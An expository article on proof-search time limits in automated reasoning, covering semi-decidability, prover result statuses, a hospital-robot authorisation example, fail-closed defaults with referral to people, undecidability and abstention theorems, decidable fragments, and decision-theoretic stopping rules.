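# Time limits on automated logical reasoning and the referral of unresolved cases to people

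## Why a search for a proof may never end

Automated reasoning is the use of computer programs to draw logical conclusions. Mathematicians use such programs on open problems, and engineers use them to check hardware and software. Some systems also use them to decide whether to permit a requested action, by searching for a proof that a set of rules allows it. In simple rule languages this search always ends. In more expressive ones it can run forever, and there is no general way to tell whether a running search will finish soon or never. Designers therefore limit the search's time, steps or memory (its budget) and decide beforehand what the system does if the budget runs out before the search ends. Often the system refuses the action for the time being and refers the question to a person.

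### Proofs and counterexamples

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001) describes a reasoning problem as a conclusion, which is the statement in question, plus assumptions, which are all the information the program is given. In an authorisation system, the assumptions are the rules and the recorded facts. The conclusion follows if it is true in every situation in which all the assumptions are true. A situation here is any collection of objects with any pattern of relations among them, including ones that could never exist in a real building. Logicians call a situation a model of a set of statements if it makes them all true. A situation in which the rules and facts hold but the conclusion is false is a counterexample, and one counterexample is enough to show that the conclusion does not follow.

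There are usually infinitely many such situations, so a prover (a program that searches for a proof) works on sentences instead. It applies fixed rules of inference, and a proof is a finite chain of these steps. Many provers work by refutation, which means they add the negation of the conclusion to the assumptions and derive consequences until they reach a contradiction. The classic inference rule is resolution, which takes "p or q" and "not q, or r" and gives "p or r". Suppose a hospital rule authorises any drug that a clinician has prescribed, and the record shows that a clinician prescribed drug D. The prover adds "D is not authorised". Resolving this with the hospital rule gives "no clinician prescribed D", and resolving that with the record gives a contradiction, which proves in two steps that D is authorised.

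Most searches generate far more formulas than the proof needs. *First-Order Theorem Proving and VAMPIRE*, by Kovács and Voronkov, includes a textbook algebra exercise that their prover, Vampire, solves in 0.007 seconds. The finished proof contains 26 formulas, but Vampire generated 203 while searching for it.

A model finder searches for a counterexample instead of a proof. Model finders commonly look for finite counterexamples, trying situations with one object, then two, then three, and so on.

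An inference system is sound if every conclusion it proves follows from the premises, and complete if it can prove every conclusion that follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ranks soundness as the more important. That ranking makes sense for authorisation, because an incomplete prover sometimes fails to find a permission that the rules grant, while an unsound one can grant a permission that they don't.

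### Semi-decidability

First-order logic is the standard language for statements about objects and their relations, built from words like "every", "some", "and", "or" and "not". Kurt Gödel proved around 1930 that it has a complete inference system, meaning every conclusion that follows from a set of rules has a finite proof. A program that works through all possible inferences without postponing any of them forever will eventually find that proof.

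When a conclusion does not follow from its premises, a program is not guaranteed to find that out. Some of these conclusions have small counterexamples that a model finder reaches quickly, but others have only infinite ones. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can correctly sort all conclusions into those that follow and those that don't. The question is semi-decidable, which means a program can always confirm a "yes" in finite time but may run forever when the answer is "no". The 1936 result also implies that no time budget computed in advance is enough to confirm every "yes".

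Automated provers can have more trouble with false statements than with true ones, as a large set of algebra problems shows. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a collaboration that took 4,694 simple algebraic laws, such as commutativity, and determined for each ordered pair whether the first implies the second, a total of 22,028,942 questions. The general problem is undecidable, but people and programs together settled every one of these cases. *Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project* (Janota, 2025) then tested the prover Vampire alone, with limits of up to 600 seconds per attempt. Vampire proved all 8,173,585 implications that hold, refuted 13,854,295 of those that fail, and left 1,062 unresolved, all of them false. Only 310 of these require an infinite counterexample, so the others have a finite one that the search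 didn't reach. The false implications were also harder for people, and the worst of them took Bolan and colleagues several months.

### Four possible results

A query to a prover and a model finder can end in four ways. TPTP's *SZS Ontology*, a standard vocabulary for reporting prover results, has names for all of them.

| Result | What the search produced | What it establishes | Status name |
|---|---|---|---|
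| Proved | A contradiction from the rules plus the negated conclusion | The conclusion follows | Theorem |
| Refuted by a counterexample | A situation where the rules hold and the conclusion fails | The conclusion does not follow | CounterSatisfiable |
| Search exhausted | No contradiction, and no inference left that would add anything new | The conclusion does not follow | CounterSatisfiable |
| Unresolved | Neither a proof nor a counterexample when the program stopped | Nothing about the conclusion | Timeout, MemoryOut or GaveUp |

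An exhausted search refutes a conjecture as well as a counterexample does, but, as Janota points out, it gives the user no counterexample to examine, and there may be no finite one. It counts as a refutation only if the inference system is complete and the program has discarded nothing relevant. Vampire can discard very large formulas to save effort, and Kovács and Voronkov explain that if the search is then exhausted, it reports "unknown" instead of a refutation.

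TPTP also has a status called ContradictoryAxioms, for rules that contradict each other. Every conclusion follows from such rules, because no situation satisfies them all and so no counterexample can exist. An authorisation system with contradictory rules could find a valid proof for any action, which is a good reason to check the rules before relying on proofs from them.

Reading "unresolved" as "false" is a mistake. All 1,062 implications left unresolved in Janota's final results were in fact false, but that depends on the generous time limit. The last long proof search, at 600 seconds, found 2,390 proofs that the earlier and mostly much shorter passes had missed. Had Janota stopped before it, those 2,390 true implications would also have been recorded as time-outs, with nothing to distinguish them from the false ones.

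*Extending the Automated Reasoning Toolbox* (Lillieström, 2019) illustrates the same point with two small examples about sets. The prover E ran for several minutes without an answer on the claim that a certain regrouping of union and set difference leaves the result unchanged. The prover SPASS found nothing in ten minutes on the claim that union is associative. The two outcomes look the same from outside, but the first claim is false (take a nonempty set A, an empty B, and C equal to A), and the second is true, because both groupings describe the smallest set that contains all three sets.

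### A hospital robot's question

Suppose a hospital robot has to check whether its rules authorise dispensing a certain drug. Its rules are these:

1. There is a clinician.
2. Every clinician answers to some clinician.
3. If one person answers to a second, and the second answers to a third, then the first answers to the third.
4. Nobody answers to themselves.

No rule mentions authorisation. The right answer is that authorisation does not follow, and yet the standard tools can run on this query indefinitely.

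Take plain resolution first. The prover adds the negated conclusion, "the drug is not authorised". This combines with nothing, since no rule contains the word. The prover can still combine the rules with each other, though. Write $a$ for the clinician in rule 1, and $s(x)$ for the clinician whom $x$ answers to under rule 2. The search then yields:

- $a$ is a clinician (rule 1).
- $s(a)$ is a clinician, and $a$ answers to $s(a)$ (rule 2).
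- $s(s(a))$ is a clinician, and $s(a)$ answers to $s(s(a))$ (rule 2 again).
- $a$ answers to $s(s(a))$ (rule 3).

Rule 2 now applies to $s(s(a))$, and so on up the chain. Each round introduces a clinician whom the earlier facts don't cover, so none of the new facts is redundant and there are always more to derive. The search never reaches a contradiction either, because the rules are consistent. Rule 3 has infinitely many consequences even without the others. Lillieström shows that resolving a transitivity rule with itself gives a rule about chains of three links, then one about chains of four, without end.

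A finite model finder can also run forever, because no finite group of clinicians satisfies all the rules. Rule 2 requires every clinician to answer to somebody. In a finite group, a path that keeps moving from each clinician to somebody they answer to must eventually return to a person already on it. By rule 3 that person answers to themselves, which rule 4 forbids. The finder can rule out size 10, or size 10,000, but there is always a larger size to try.

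A counterexample does exist, but it is infinite. Imagine one clinician for every whole number, each answering to everybody with a higher number, and a drug that is not authorised. All four rules hold. (This also shows that the rules are consistent, as the argument about resolution assumed.)

A pharmacist reading the rules could see straight away that they authorise nothing, because they only cover who answers to whom. The pharmacist would probably also notice that rule 2 is wrong, since no hospital has an endless staff and somebody at the top answers to no other clinician. Whoever wrote the rule presumably forgot the chief. If the rule is changed to "every clinician except a chief answers to some clinician", a hospital whose only clinician is a chief satisfies every rule and leaves the drug unauthorised, so a model finder stops almost at once. Plain resolution would still keep running, which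 is one reason to run both kinds of program.

A cleverer prover could quite possibly have stopped on the original rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the set-of-support strategy, which never combines two of the original rules with each other. If every inference has to trace back to the negated conclusion, the hospital search ends immediately, because the negated conclusion can't be combined with any of the rules. But the strategy is complete only if the original rules are consistent, which the endless search was failing to establish. Simplifying the query beforehand doesn't remove that problem. According to Kovács and Voronkov's *First-Order Theorem Proving*, one of Vampire's first steps is to eliminate "pure" predicates, roughly those that occur only negated or only un-negated. "Authorised" is pure, so this step drops it, but the prover must still determine whether the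 four rules contradict each other.

Researchers have also built tools for queries whose only counterexamples are infinite. Teucke, Voigt and Weidenbach (2019), in *On the Expressivity and Applicability of Model Representation Formalisms*, give a set of three formulas with this property. One proof method runs forever on the set, but stops if an extra transformation is applied to the input. Elad, Padon and Shoham (2023), in *An Infinite Needle in a Finite Haystack*, describe FEST, a tool that finds finite descriptions of certain infinite situations. It succeeded on all 21 of their test problems, where existing tools, including Vampire, Z3 and cvc5, produced no answer. A specialised tool might well settle the hospital query, which is hard for plain resolution and for finite model finders, but no tool can settle every query of this kind.

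Mistakes like the one in rule 2 also occur in real work. Elad and colleagues say that infinite counterexamples are typical when first-order rules only approximate something finite, such as the rounds of a network protocol, and that seeing the counterexample helps the user find the missing rule. In Lillieström's union-and-difference example, the program Infinox showed that any counterexample would have to be infinite. The reason in its output revealed the error, which was that the definitions did not separate sets from their elements. After this was corrected, the model finder Paradox found a counterexample of size 2.

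### From query to referral

Kovács and Voronkov advise users always to run Vampire with a time limit. A system that acts on the results also needs a plan for when the limit arrives. The basic design has five steps:

1. **Query.** The system turns the proposed action into a logical question, for example whether "dispensing this drug is authorised" follows from the rules and the record.
2. **Search under a budget.** It runs a prover, and preferably a model finder too, up to a fixed limit. Often this is a portfolio: several programs, or several strategies of one program, work on the same query and the system takes the first answer. Bártek, Bhayat and colleagues (2025), in *The Vampire Diary*, recommend a portfolio of strategies over a single attempt. Vampire accepts limits on time, on memory and on the number of processor instructions, and they note that instruction limits tend to give more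 stable results across machines than time limits.
3. **Verdict or time-out.** Either the search settles the question, or the budget runs out and the query becomes an unresolved case.
4. **Default action.** The system does whatever its designers chose for unresolved cases.
5. **Referral.** It passes the case to a person, who decides it.

A system is fail-closed if it refuses an action when the check gives no verdict, and fail-open if it allows the action. A fail-closed robot leaves the drug in the cabinet, which is the cautious choice unless the patient urgently needs it. The wording of the query can also make a system fail-open, perhaps without anyone having decided that it should be. If the robot checks whether a drug is forbidden, and dispenses whatever it can't prove forbidden, it will dispense the drug whenever the check times out.

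The hospital rules don't forbid the drug, either. All four rules also hold for the same endless staff if the drug is authorised, so neither "authorised" nor "not authorised" follows from them. The robot refuses because of a convention outside the logic, that it does only what it can prove authorised. Under that convention, refuted and unresolved queries both lead to refusal. A refutation settles what the rules imply, so the refusal can stand, but in an unresolved case the rules may in fact grant permission, or may contain a fault, that the search hasn't revealed.

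In the hospital, the fault would affect much more than requests for one drug. Every situation that satisfies the original four rules is infinite, so no query tested against them can have a finite counterexample. For any request that the rules don't authorise, plain resolution keeps running and a finite model finder finds no counterexample at any size. The robot could still prove authorisations that follow from any other rules it has, but until somebody corrected rule 2, every request it would otherwise refuse would time out and go to a member of staff.

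## What the theorems rule out and what they leave possible

No tool can settle every query like the hospital robot's, because no program can determine for every statement in first-order logic whether it is provable. Church (1936), in *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem*, and Turing (1936), in *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, independently proved this ("Entscheidungsproblem" is German for "decision problem").

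For any computing machine M, Turing's proof constructs a formula that describes how M works and asserts that M prints a 0 at some point. The formula is provable if and only if M prints a 0. A program that decided provability could therefore determine whether any machine will ever print a 0, but Turing had shown earlier in the same paper that no program can do that. Textbooks now usually present this as the halting problem, the result that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops.

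### No budget is enough for every query

It follows in a few lines that nobody can compute a sufficient budget in advance. Write out the rules, the facts and the conclusion as one query of $n$ symbols. Suppose there were a computable function $f$ such that every provable query of $n$ symbols has a proof of at most $f(n)$ symbols. Then the following program would decide provability:

1. Count the symbols in the query and compute $f(n)$.
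2. List every string of at most $f(n)$ symbols. There are finitely many.
3. Check whether any of them is a proof of the conclusion. Checking a proof is mechanical and always ends.
4. If one is, answer "provable". If none is, answer "not provable".

Church and Turing showed that no such program exists, so there is no such function. Peter Smith's textbook chapter *Speed-up* (2013) gives the same argument for a narrower class of functions, and Pudlak (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, states the general result. The length has to be measured in symbols because a single line can be arbitrarily long, so a limit on lines leaves infinitely many candidate proofs to check. Buss (1989), in *The Undecidability of k-Provability*, proved that for one standard proof system no program can decide whether a formula has a proof of at most $k$ lines.

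Time budgets fail for the same reason. If a prover confirmed every provable query of $n$ symbols within $g(n)$ steps, for some computable $g$, one could decide provability by running it for $g(n)$ steps and treating the lack of a proof as a "no". Constant functions are computable, so no fixed limit is enough for every query, whether it is ten seconds or ten years. A limit that doubles with each extra symbol is also computable, so it isn't enough either. Every computable budget misses infinitely many provable queries, because if it missed only finitely many, adding a table of those queries would give a complete decision method.

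Kurt Gödel showed in 1936 how to construct short statements whose shortest proofs are enormous. One example is "this statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic of fewer than a googolplex symbols". Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and a googolplex is 1 followed by $10^{100}$ zeros. If the axioms are consistent, the statement has no proof that short, because the axioms would also prove that the short proof exists, and therefore that the statement is false. It does have a longer proof, which checks every shorter string of symbols and shows that none is a proof of the statement. Anyone who assumes the axioms are consistent can see in a few lines that the statement is true.

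A program can recognise some endless searches by their patterns, such as the one new clinician in every round of the hospital search. But no program can catch every endless search without also stopping some that would have succeeded. Lampert and Nakano (2024), in *Explaining the undecidability of first-order logic*, point out that Turing's proof also rules out solving the decision problem by detecting patterns in a prover's behaviour.

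A time budget can still be enough for a particular system. There are only finitely many queries of any given length, so some budget covers all the provable ones, even though no program can compute that budget for every length. A hospital whose requests are all much alike may never send its prover a hard one. Designers have to measure how often hard queries come up, because the theorems don't determine it.

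### When an accurate system has to abstain

A prover that is never wrong and always stops must sometimes answer "don't know". Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that this happens even on some questions that a person can answer in a few lines. They define their terms as follows:

- A system is **accurate** if it answers every question either correctly or not at all.
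- A group of people **trusts** a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate. The assumption may rest on proof or on testing, and it may be wrong.
- A system is **human-level** if it can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. A randomised system only needs some chance above zero of solving it.

Their main theorem is that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. The version most relevant to time limits is about whether a program halts within $T$ steps, which anyone can decide by running the program for $T$ steps. For every deterministic, accurate and trusted system $A$, and every $T$, there is a program about which $A$ must answer "don't know" if $A$ runs for at most $T - c$ steps, where $c$ is a fixed overhead. Yet a short proof, whose size does not grow with $T$, shows that this program does not halt within $T$ steps.

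The proof constructs a program $D$ that does the opposite of what $A$ predicts. (To let $D$ refer to itself, Panigrahy and Sharan give a program its own code as input.) $D$ works like this:

1. Run $A$ on the question "does $D$ halt within $T$ steps?"
2. If $A$ answers "no", halt at once.
3. If $A$ answers anything else, loop forever.

$D$ can only halt after $A$ has answered "no". If $D$ then halted within $T$ steps, the answer would be false, which is impossible because $A$ is accurate. So $D$ does not halt within $T$ steps, and "no" is the correct answer. But $A$ can't give this answer within $T - c$ steps, because $D$ needs only $c$ more steps to read it and halt, which would make the answer false. $A$ can't answer "yes" either, since that is also false. So if $A$ answers within $T - c$ steps, its answer must be "don't know".

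If $T$ is a million and $c$ is 20, $A$ has to abstain at any budget up to 999,980 steps, so it can barely improve on running $D$ for the full million steps.

The person's short proof assumes that $A$ is accurate, so somebody who doubted this could not use it. The prover doesn't have to be human, because a second program that made the same assumption could answer the question about $D$ just as quickly. That program would have its own equivalent of $D$. Panigrahy and Sharan make the same point about retraining $A$ to handle $D$, which produces a new system for which one can construct a new problem program. If a system refers its unresolved cases, its "don't know" therefore does not measure how hard a case would be for somebody else, and a different checker might settle the case before a person has to.

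A system that is allowed to be wrong some of the time must still abstain on some programs. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems that always stop and that, unless they abstain, answer "halts" with a probability within 0.25 of the program's true probability of halting. For each such system, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99, but the system always abstains on it.

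These are worst-case results, and Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. A request to dispense a drug does not normally contain a copy of the program that checks it. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest, "somewhat more speculatively", that such self-reference may become plausible as systems become more general. It seems possible for a software agent to consult a copy of its own checker and then do the opposite, but such an agent would probably have been built or trained to defeat the check.

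### A robot and a railway switch

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, apply the halting problem to a moral choice. They start from the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading for a group of people, a bystander can divert it towards others, and neither choice is clearly right. They then change the story so that a right choice exists, nothing depends on chance and the robot making the choice has all the information, but no program can always work out which choice is right.

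In the final version, an engineer with a criminal past has written the software for an automatic railway switch. She says she has reformed, and she hands over the source code. A robot must hold her until it has determined whether the software could, on any input, send a train onto a track where people are working. If it could, she must stay in custody; otherwise, the robot must eventually release her and let her install the software. She also promises that the software always finishes within $c \cdot n + c$ steps on an input of $n$ symbols.

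Even with the promise, which rules out endless loops in the software, no robot can judge all switch software correctly. For any program $B$ and input $y$, we can write switch software that receives a signal of length $n$, simulates $B$ on $y$ for $n$ steps, and sends the train towards the workers if $B$ has halted by then. Otherwise it sets the switch safely. This software always finishes on time. It is dangerous on some signal if $B$ ever halts on $y$, and harmless otherwise. A robot that could judge all such software correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

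The robot can still test longer and longer signals, and if the software is dangerous, the tests will eventually show it. If the software is harmless, the testing may never end, so the only people the robot might hold forever are innocent.

Englert and colleagues adapt the story to military drones that inspect the autopilots of suspicious vehicles and destroy those running malicious software. They conclude that autonomous weapons cannot always act morally even where a right choice exists, and they support a ban. Passamonti (2024) later used the halting problem in a similar way, to argue that machines which infer explicit moral principles from the bottom up cannot replicate human moral reasoning.

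### Objections to the switch argument

In 2014, readers of the technology site Slashdot raised several objections in the comments on KentuckyFC's post *Halting Problem Proves That Lethal Robots Cannot Correctly Decide To Kill Humans*. One was that real computers have finite memory. A deterministic machine with finitely many states must either stop or return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever, and an observer who waits long enough can tell which. The commenter gave the example of a tiny machine with 16,384 states.

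This is correct, and it means that the theorem does not strictly apply to any physical railway switch, but it doesn't help the robot much. The number of states doubles with every bit of memory, so a single kilobyte (8,192 bits) allows about $10^{2466}$ of them. Limiting the length of the signals doesn't help much either. The software is guaranteed to finish, so the robot could then try every signal, but there are about $10^{30}$ signals of 100 bits, and trying a billion a second would take some 40 trillion years. Other methods are often much faster, but Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem, in which every quantity is finite, shows that for any accurate, deterministic method there are questions about programs that it can't answer much faster than by running the program in full, though a different method might. Their result is probably the better guide for real machines. It limits what a method can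 answer in the time available rather than what it can ever answer, and a robot that has to act has the same problem either way.

Another commenter objected that the robot doesn't need a correct answer for every program, only for reasonable ones. If the code is so convoluted that verification fails, the robot can fail closed and presume guilt. Englert and colleagues recommend something close to this for real machines. They want regulators to require the producer to supply a specification, the software, and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. The producer then has to find the proof, and can write the program with that in mind. The regulator only has to check the proof, which always ends and, as Pudlak notes, must be feasible for anything that counts as a formal proof.

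The drawback is that the robot rejects some harmless software. The 2026 paper *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* shows that no set of acceptance rules avoids this entirely. By Englert and colleagues' standard, the robot still acts wrongly, since it should have allowed the harmless software. But much of the moral force of their story comes from the engineer being held in custody. A robot that could decline the software and let the engineer go home would also make mistakes, but each one would only require somebody to rewrite the switch's software.

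Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) make a related proposal for AI systems in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that no program can determine whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned (roughly, whether its outputs meet a chosen standard), and propose building models from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned and requiring that the models always halt. The railway example suggests that the assurance of alignment comes mainly from the proved components, because the engineer's software also always halts and that was not enough to make it checkable.

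Melo and colleagues rely on Rice's theorem, which extends the halting result to every non-trivial property of what a program computes. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) argues that the theorem does not in general apply to traits of machines such as being moral or contained, so deciding whether a machine has them is not necessarily impossible. This weakens sweeping claims about machine morality. It does not affect the railway argument, because Englert and colleagues derive their result for one precisely specified behaviour directly from the halting problem, without using Rice's theorem.

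The most important objection to referral is that people face the same limit. If a Turing machine can simulate human reasoning, no person can judge all switch software correctly either. Englert and colleagues deliberately make no claim about the human guard in their story. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have argued that Gödel's results give people an advantage over machines, but their argument is heavily contested. Panigrahy and Sharan don't rely on it, and they cite, as a core objection to it, that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound. Even if people had an extraordinary ability to spot endless loops, it would only move the limit. *No finite rulebook* considers a machine with an "oracle", an imaginary device that solves the halting problem for ordinary programs. Such a machine still can't solve the halting problem for machines like itself.

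The 2014 argument does not show that a person would choose better than the robot, so it can't justify a ban on autonomous weapons without some further premise about people. There may be other good reasons for a ban. As one Slashdot commenter put it, the robots don't need to be perfect, only better than humans. The case for referral has to be that people can do things a prover can't, not that they can decide what is undecidable. The guard could ask the engineer to simplify her code. The hospital pharmacist can correct rule 2, call the prescriber, or take responsibility for a decision without a proof.

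### Logics in which every search ends

Designers can also avoid endless searches by writing the rules in a more restricted language. Turing mentions that solutions already existed for many restricted arrangements of "every" and "some". Logicians call such a language a decidable fragment if some program answers every query in it. In several well-known fragments, any query that has a counterexample has one below a size that a program can compute from the query, so a model finder can stop when it reaches that size.

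| Restriction | Why the search can always end | What the hospital can no longer state |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no facts only, without "every" or "some" (propositional logic) | $n$ facts allow only $2^n$ situations | A general rule about clinicians, except by repeating it for each one by name |
| Properties of single objects, but no relations between objects | $k$ properties allow only $2^k$ kinds of object, and a counterexample needs at most one of each kind | Who answers to whom |
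| No rule under which each object requires a further, unnamed object | A counterexample needs at most the objects that the query names or says exist | "Every clinician answers to some clinician" (rule 2) |
| At most two variables in any rule | Any counterexample can shrink to a finite one of bounded size | "If one person answers to a second, and the second answers to a third, then the first answers to the third" (rule 3) |

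Either of the last two restrictions would have ended the hospital search. Without rule 2, a hospital with a single clinician who answers to nobody is a counterexample. Without rule 3, a hospital with two clinicians who answer to each other is also a counterexample. In both cases the drug is unauthorised, and a model finder stops almost at once.

The losses can be manageable. A hospital that can't write "every prescription has some countersignature" can require the record to name the person who countersigned. The third restriction also still allows "some" in the condition of a rule, as in "a drug is authorised if some clinician has prescribed it". But relaxing the restrictions slightly can make provability undecidable again. According to Church's note, it is already undecidable for formulas that begin with three "there is" phrases followed only by "for every" phrases.

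Keeping the full language and ignoring infinite situations would make matters worse in one respect, even though hospitals are finite. A program could then find a counterexample whenever one exists, but Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can confirm every conclusion that holds in all finite situations. Some permissions might therefore never arrive. More alarmingly, no finite situation satisfies the hospital's four original rules, so no conclusion would have a counterexample and every drug would count as authorised.

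### Searches that end too late

A search that is guaranteed to end may still not end in time. Even propositional logic has simple truths whose resolution proofs are all exponentially long, which Pudlak calls very important information for designers of provers. The standard example is the pigeonhole principle, which implies, for instance, that eleven patients can't each have their own bed in a ward with ten beds. A person sees this by counting, but resolution has no way to count, and the length of its shortest proof grows exponentially with the number of beds. Translating general rules into propositional logic can also make the problem much larger. In a hospital with 200 staff, rule 3 turns into 8 million separate statements, one for each way of filling its three places.

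Many useful fragments are harder than propositional logic, and computer scientists use complexity classes to describe how hard they are. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a program can answer, with no limit on time, using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. A program with $m$ bits of memory has roughly $2^m$ possible states, so it can run for about that many steps before it must stop or repeat itself. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is in PSPACE and every other problem in the class translates into it quickly. A fast method for one PSPACE-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for all of them. Nobody has found such a method, and most experts believe none exists.

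A typical PSPACE-complete problem is to decide whether there is a setting for the first switch such that, whatever the setting of the second, there is a setting for the third, and so on, that makes a given formula true. A program can check the combinations one at a time and reuse the same memory, so it needs very little. But 60 switches have about $10^{18}$ combinations, and checking them all at a billion a second takes more than 36 years. Good solvers skip most of the combinations on most inputs, which is why such problems are often manageable in practice. One deployed checker of access policies routinely answers PSPACE-complete queries, though it too needs a procedure for handling time-outs.

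The 2026 paper *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* distinguishes the two obstacles, using "undecidability" for questions that no program can always answer and "intractability" for those, like the PSPACE-complete ones, that take too many resources. A time-out looks the same in both cases, but the options afterward differ. In a decidable fragment, a complete program that times out would have reached an answer eventually, so a larger budget or a faster machine could help, though the time or computing power needed may be absurdly large. In full first-order logic, the program might never have reached an answer. Some designers accept that risk because a less expressive logic could not state their rules. One example is LogiKEy, a framework for ethical and legal reasoning that uses higher-order logic, which is even more expressive than first-order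 logic.

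## When more searching stops being worth its cost

A designer who can't compute how long a query will take can still use decision theory to judge how long it is worth waiting. The expected value of computation is how much better the decision is likely to be if the system searches for longer before acting than if it acts now. Subtracting the loss caused by the delay gives the net value, and the system should keep searching while the net value is positive. If another minute of search has a 10% chance of preventing a mistake that would cause a loss of 50, that minute is worth 5, so the search should continue if a minute's delay causes a loss of less than 5.

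Horvitz (1987) proposed weighing the benefits of more computation against the disadvantages of acting on a partial result in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*. Dean and Boddy (1988) introduced the term "anytime algorithm" in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* for a procedure that a user can interrupt at any moment and still get a result, whose value depends on how long the procedure has run. Russell (1990) applied the value of computation to individual steps of a search in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*. *Principles of Metareasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1991) is one of the field's standard references on metareasoning, which is reasoning about how much to reason.

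An ordinary prover interrupted just before it finishes has no proof, just as at the start, so it is not an anytime algorithm. In *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth*, Horvitz and Klein (1995) found a way to use the interrupted search to estimate the probability that the conclusion follows.

### A probability from an unfinished search

Horvitz and Klein used propositional logic and a procedure called the matrix method, which looks for a counterexample. The program adds the negated conclusion to the assumptions and rewrites everything as a list of clauses, each of which joins simple statements with "or". It then tries to pick one statement from every clause without a contradiction. Each possible selection is called a path. A path is closed if it contains both a statement and its negation, and open otherwise. An open path describes a counterexample, so one is enough to refute the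 conclusion. If every path is closed, the conclusion follows.

Suppose the hospital robot asks whether a drug is authorised, and the clauses are these:

1. The drug is not authorised (the negated conclusion).
2. No clinician prescribed the drug, or the drug is authorised.
3. There is no emergency, or the drug is authorised.
4. A clinician prescribed the drug, or there is an emergency.

There are $1 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ paths. Picking "authorised" from clause 2 contradicts clause 1 whatever the program picks from clauses 3 and 4, so this closes four paths. Picking "no clinician prescribed the drug" from clause 2 and "authorised" from clause 3 closes two more. The last two paths combine "no clinician prescribed the drug" with "there is no emergency", and either choice from clause 4 contradicts one of these. All eight paths are closed, so the drug is authorised. Without clause 4,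 the program would have found an open path with no prescription, no emergency and no authorisation.

The number of paths is fixed before the search starts, so the program can report what fraction of them it has ruled out. With $n$ clauses of $m$ statements each, there are $m^n$ paths, and a contradiction at clause $k$ rules out $m^{n-k}$ of them.

Horvitz and Klein ran the method on 750 random problems, each with 20 clauses of three statements, which makes $3^{20}$ or about 3.5 billion paths. Every path was closed in 30% of the problems, so the prior probability that a conclusion follows, before any search, was 0.3. For the other problems, they recorded how much of the space the program searched before it reached an open path. In 20% of these problems, it had still not found one after searching 40% of the space.

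Bayes' rule turns these figures into a belief. Let $p$ be the prior probability that the conclusion follows, and let $q$ be the probability that the search gets this far without an open path when the conclusion does *not* follow. (When it does follow, there is no open path to find, so the search is certain to get this far.) Then

$$P(\text{follows} \mid \text{no open path yet}) = \frac{p}{p + q(1-p)} = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.3}{0.44} \approx 0.68.$$

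In whole numbers, about 225 of the 750 conclusions follow and 525 don't. By the 40% mark the program has refuted 420 of the 525, which leaves 105. Together with the 225 that follow, that makes 330 searches still running, and the conclusion follows in 68% of them.

Horvitz and Klein then added a heuristic that reorders the statements within each clause before the search starts. With it, only 8% of the false conclusions remained unrefuted at the 40% mark. This reduces the number of such problems from 105 to 42 and raises the belief to 225 out of 267, or 0.84. The program has covered the same share of the space in both cases, but failing to find a counterexample is stronger evidence when the search usually finds them early.

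Horvitz and Klein built these problems from only four basic statements, which can be true or false in 16 combinations, so a 16-row table would settle any of them. The experiment shows how to do the calculation but doesn't show that it would save anyone time. The prior also depends heavily on where the queries come from. Across all of Horvitz and Klein's trials, the share of conclusions that follow ranged from 0.3 to 0.6. At a prior of 0.6, with $q$ still at 0.2, the belief after searching 40% of the space would be 0.88 instead of 0.68. A hospital would have to estimate the prior and $q$ from its own past queries.

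### Acting now or searching on

What the robot should do with a belief of 0.68 depends on what its mistakes cost. The following losses are invented for illustration. Dispensing a forbidden drug costs 100, withholding a permitted drug costs 10, and correct decisions cost nothing. If the belief that the drug is permitted is $p$, dispensing has an expected loss of $100(1-p)$ and withholding has an expected loss of $10p$. The two are equal at

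$$p^* = \frac{100}{100 + 10} \approx 0.91,$$

which is a special case of Horvitz and Klein's general formula for a choice between two actions. Above this threshold the robot should dispense, and below it the robot should withhold. At 0.68 dispensing would lose 32 on average and withholding only 6.8, so if the robot has to act immediately it should withhold.

If the robot can wait, it can also search more paths. For one more path, Horvitz and Klein give the net value as

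$$\text{NEVC} = h \cdot U_{\text{refuted}} + (1-h) \cdot U_1 - U_0.$$

Here $h$ is the probability that the next path is open, which would end the search. $U_{\text{refuted}}$ is the utility of the best action after a refutation, $U_1$ is the expected utility of the best action if the path turns out to be closed, and $U_0$ is the expected utility of acting now. $U_{\text{refuted}}$ and $U_1$ include the loss caused by the delay. $h$ equals the probability that the conclusion doesn't follow, multiplied by the chance that the next path is open in that case. That chance is roughly the number of open paths divided by the number of paths still unexplored.

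Under this formula, the robot in the hospital example should stop searching, which is probably wrong. The robot withholds the drug if the next path is open, and it still withholds the drug if the path is closed, because the belief rises only slightly above 0.68. Checking one more path can't change the decision, so it has no value and takes a little time. But finishing the search would establish whether the drug is permitted and so remove the whole expected loss of 6.8. The benefit starts only when the belief passes 0.91, which requires the program to have refuted about 96% of the false conclusions.

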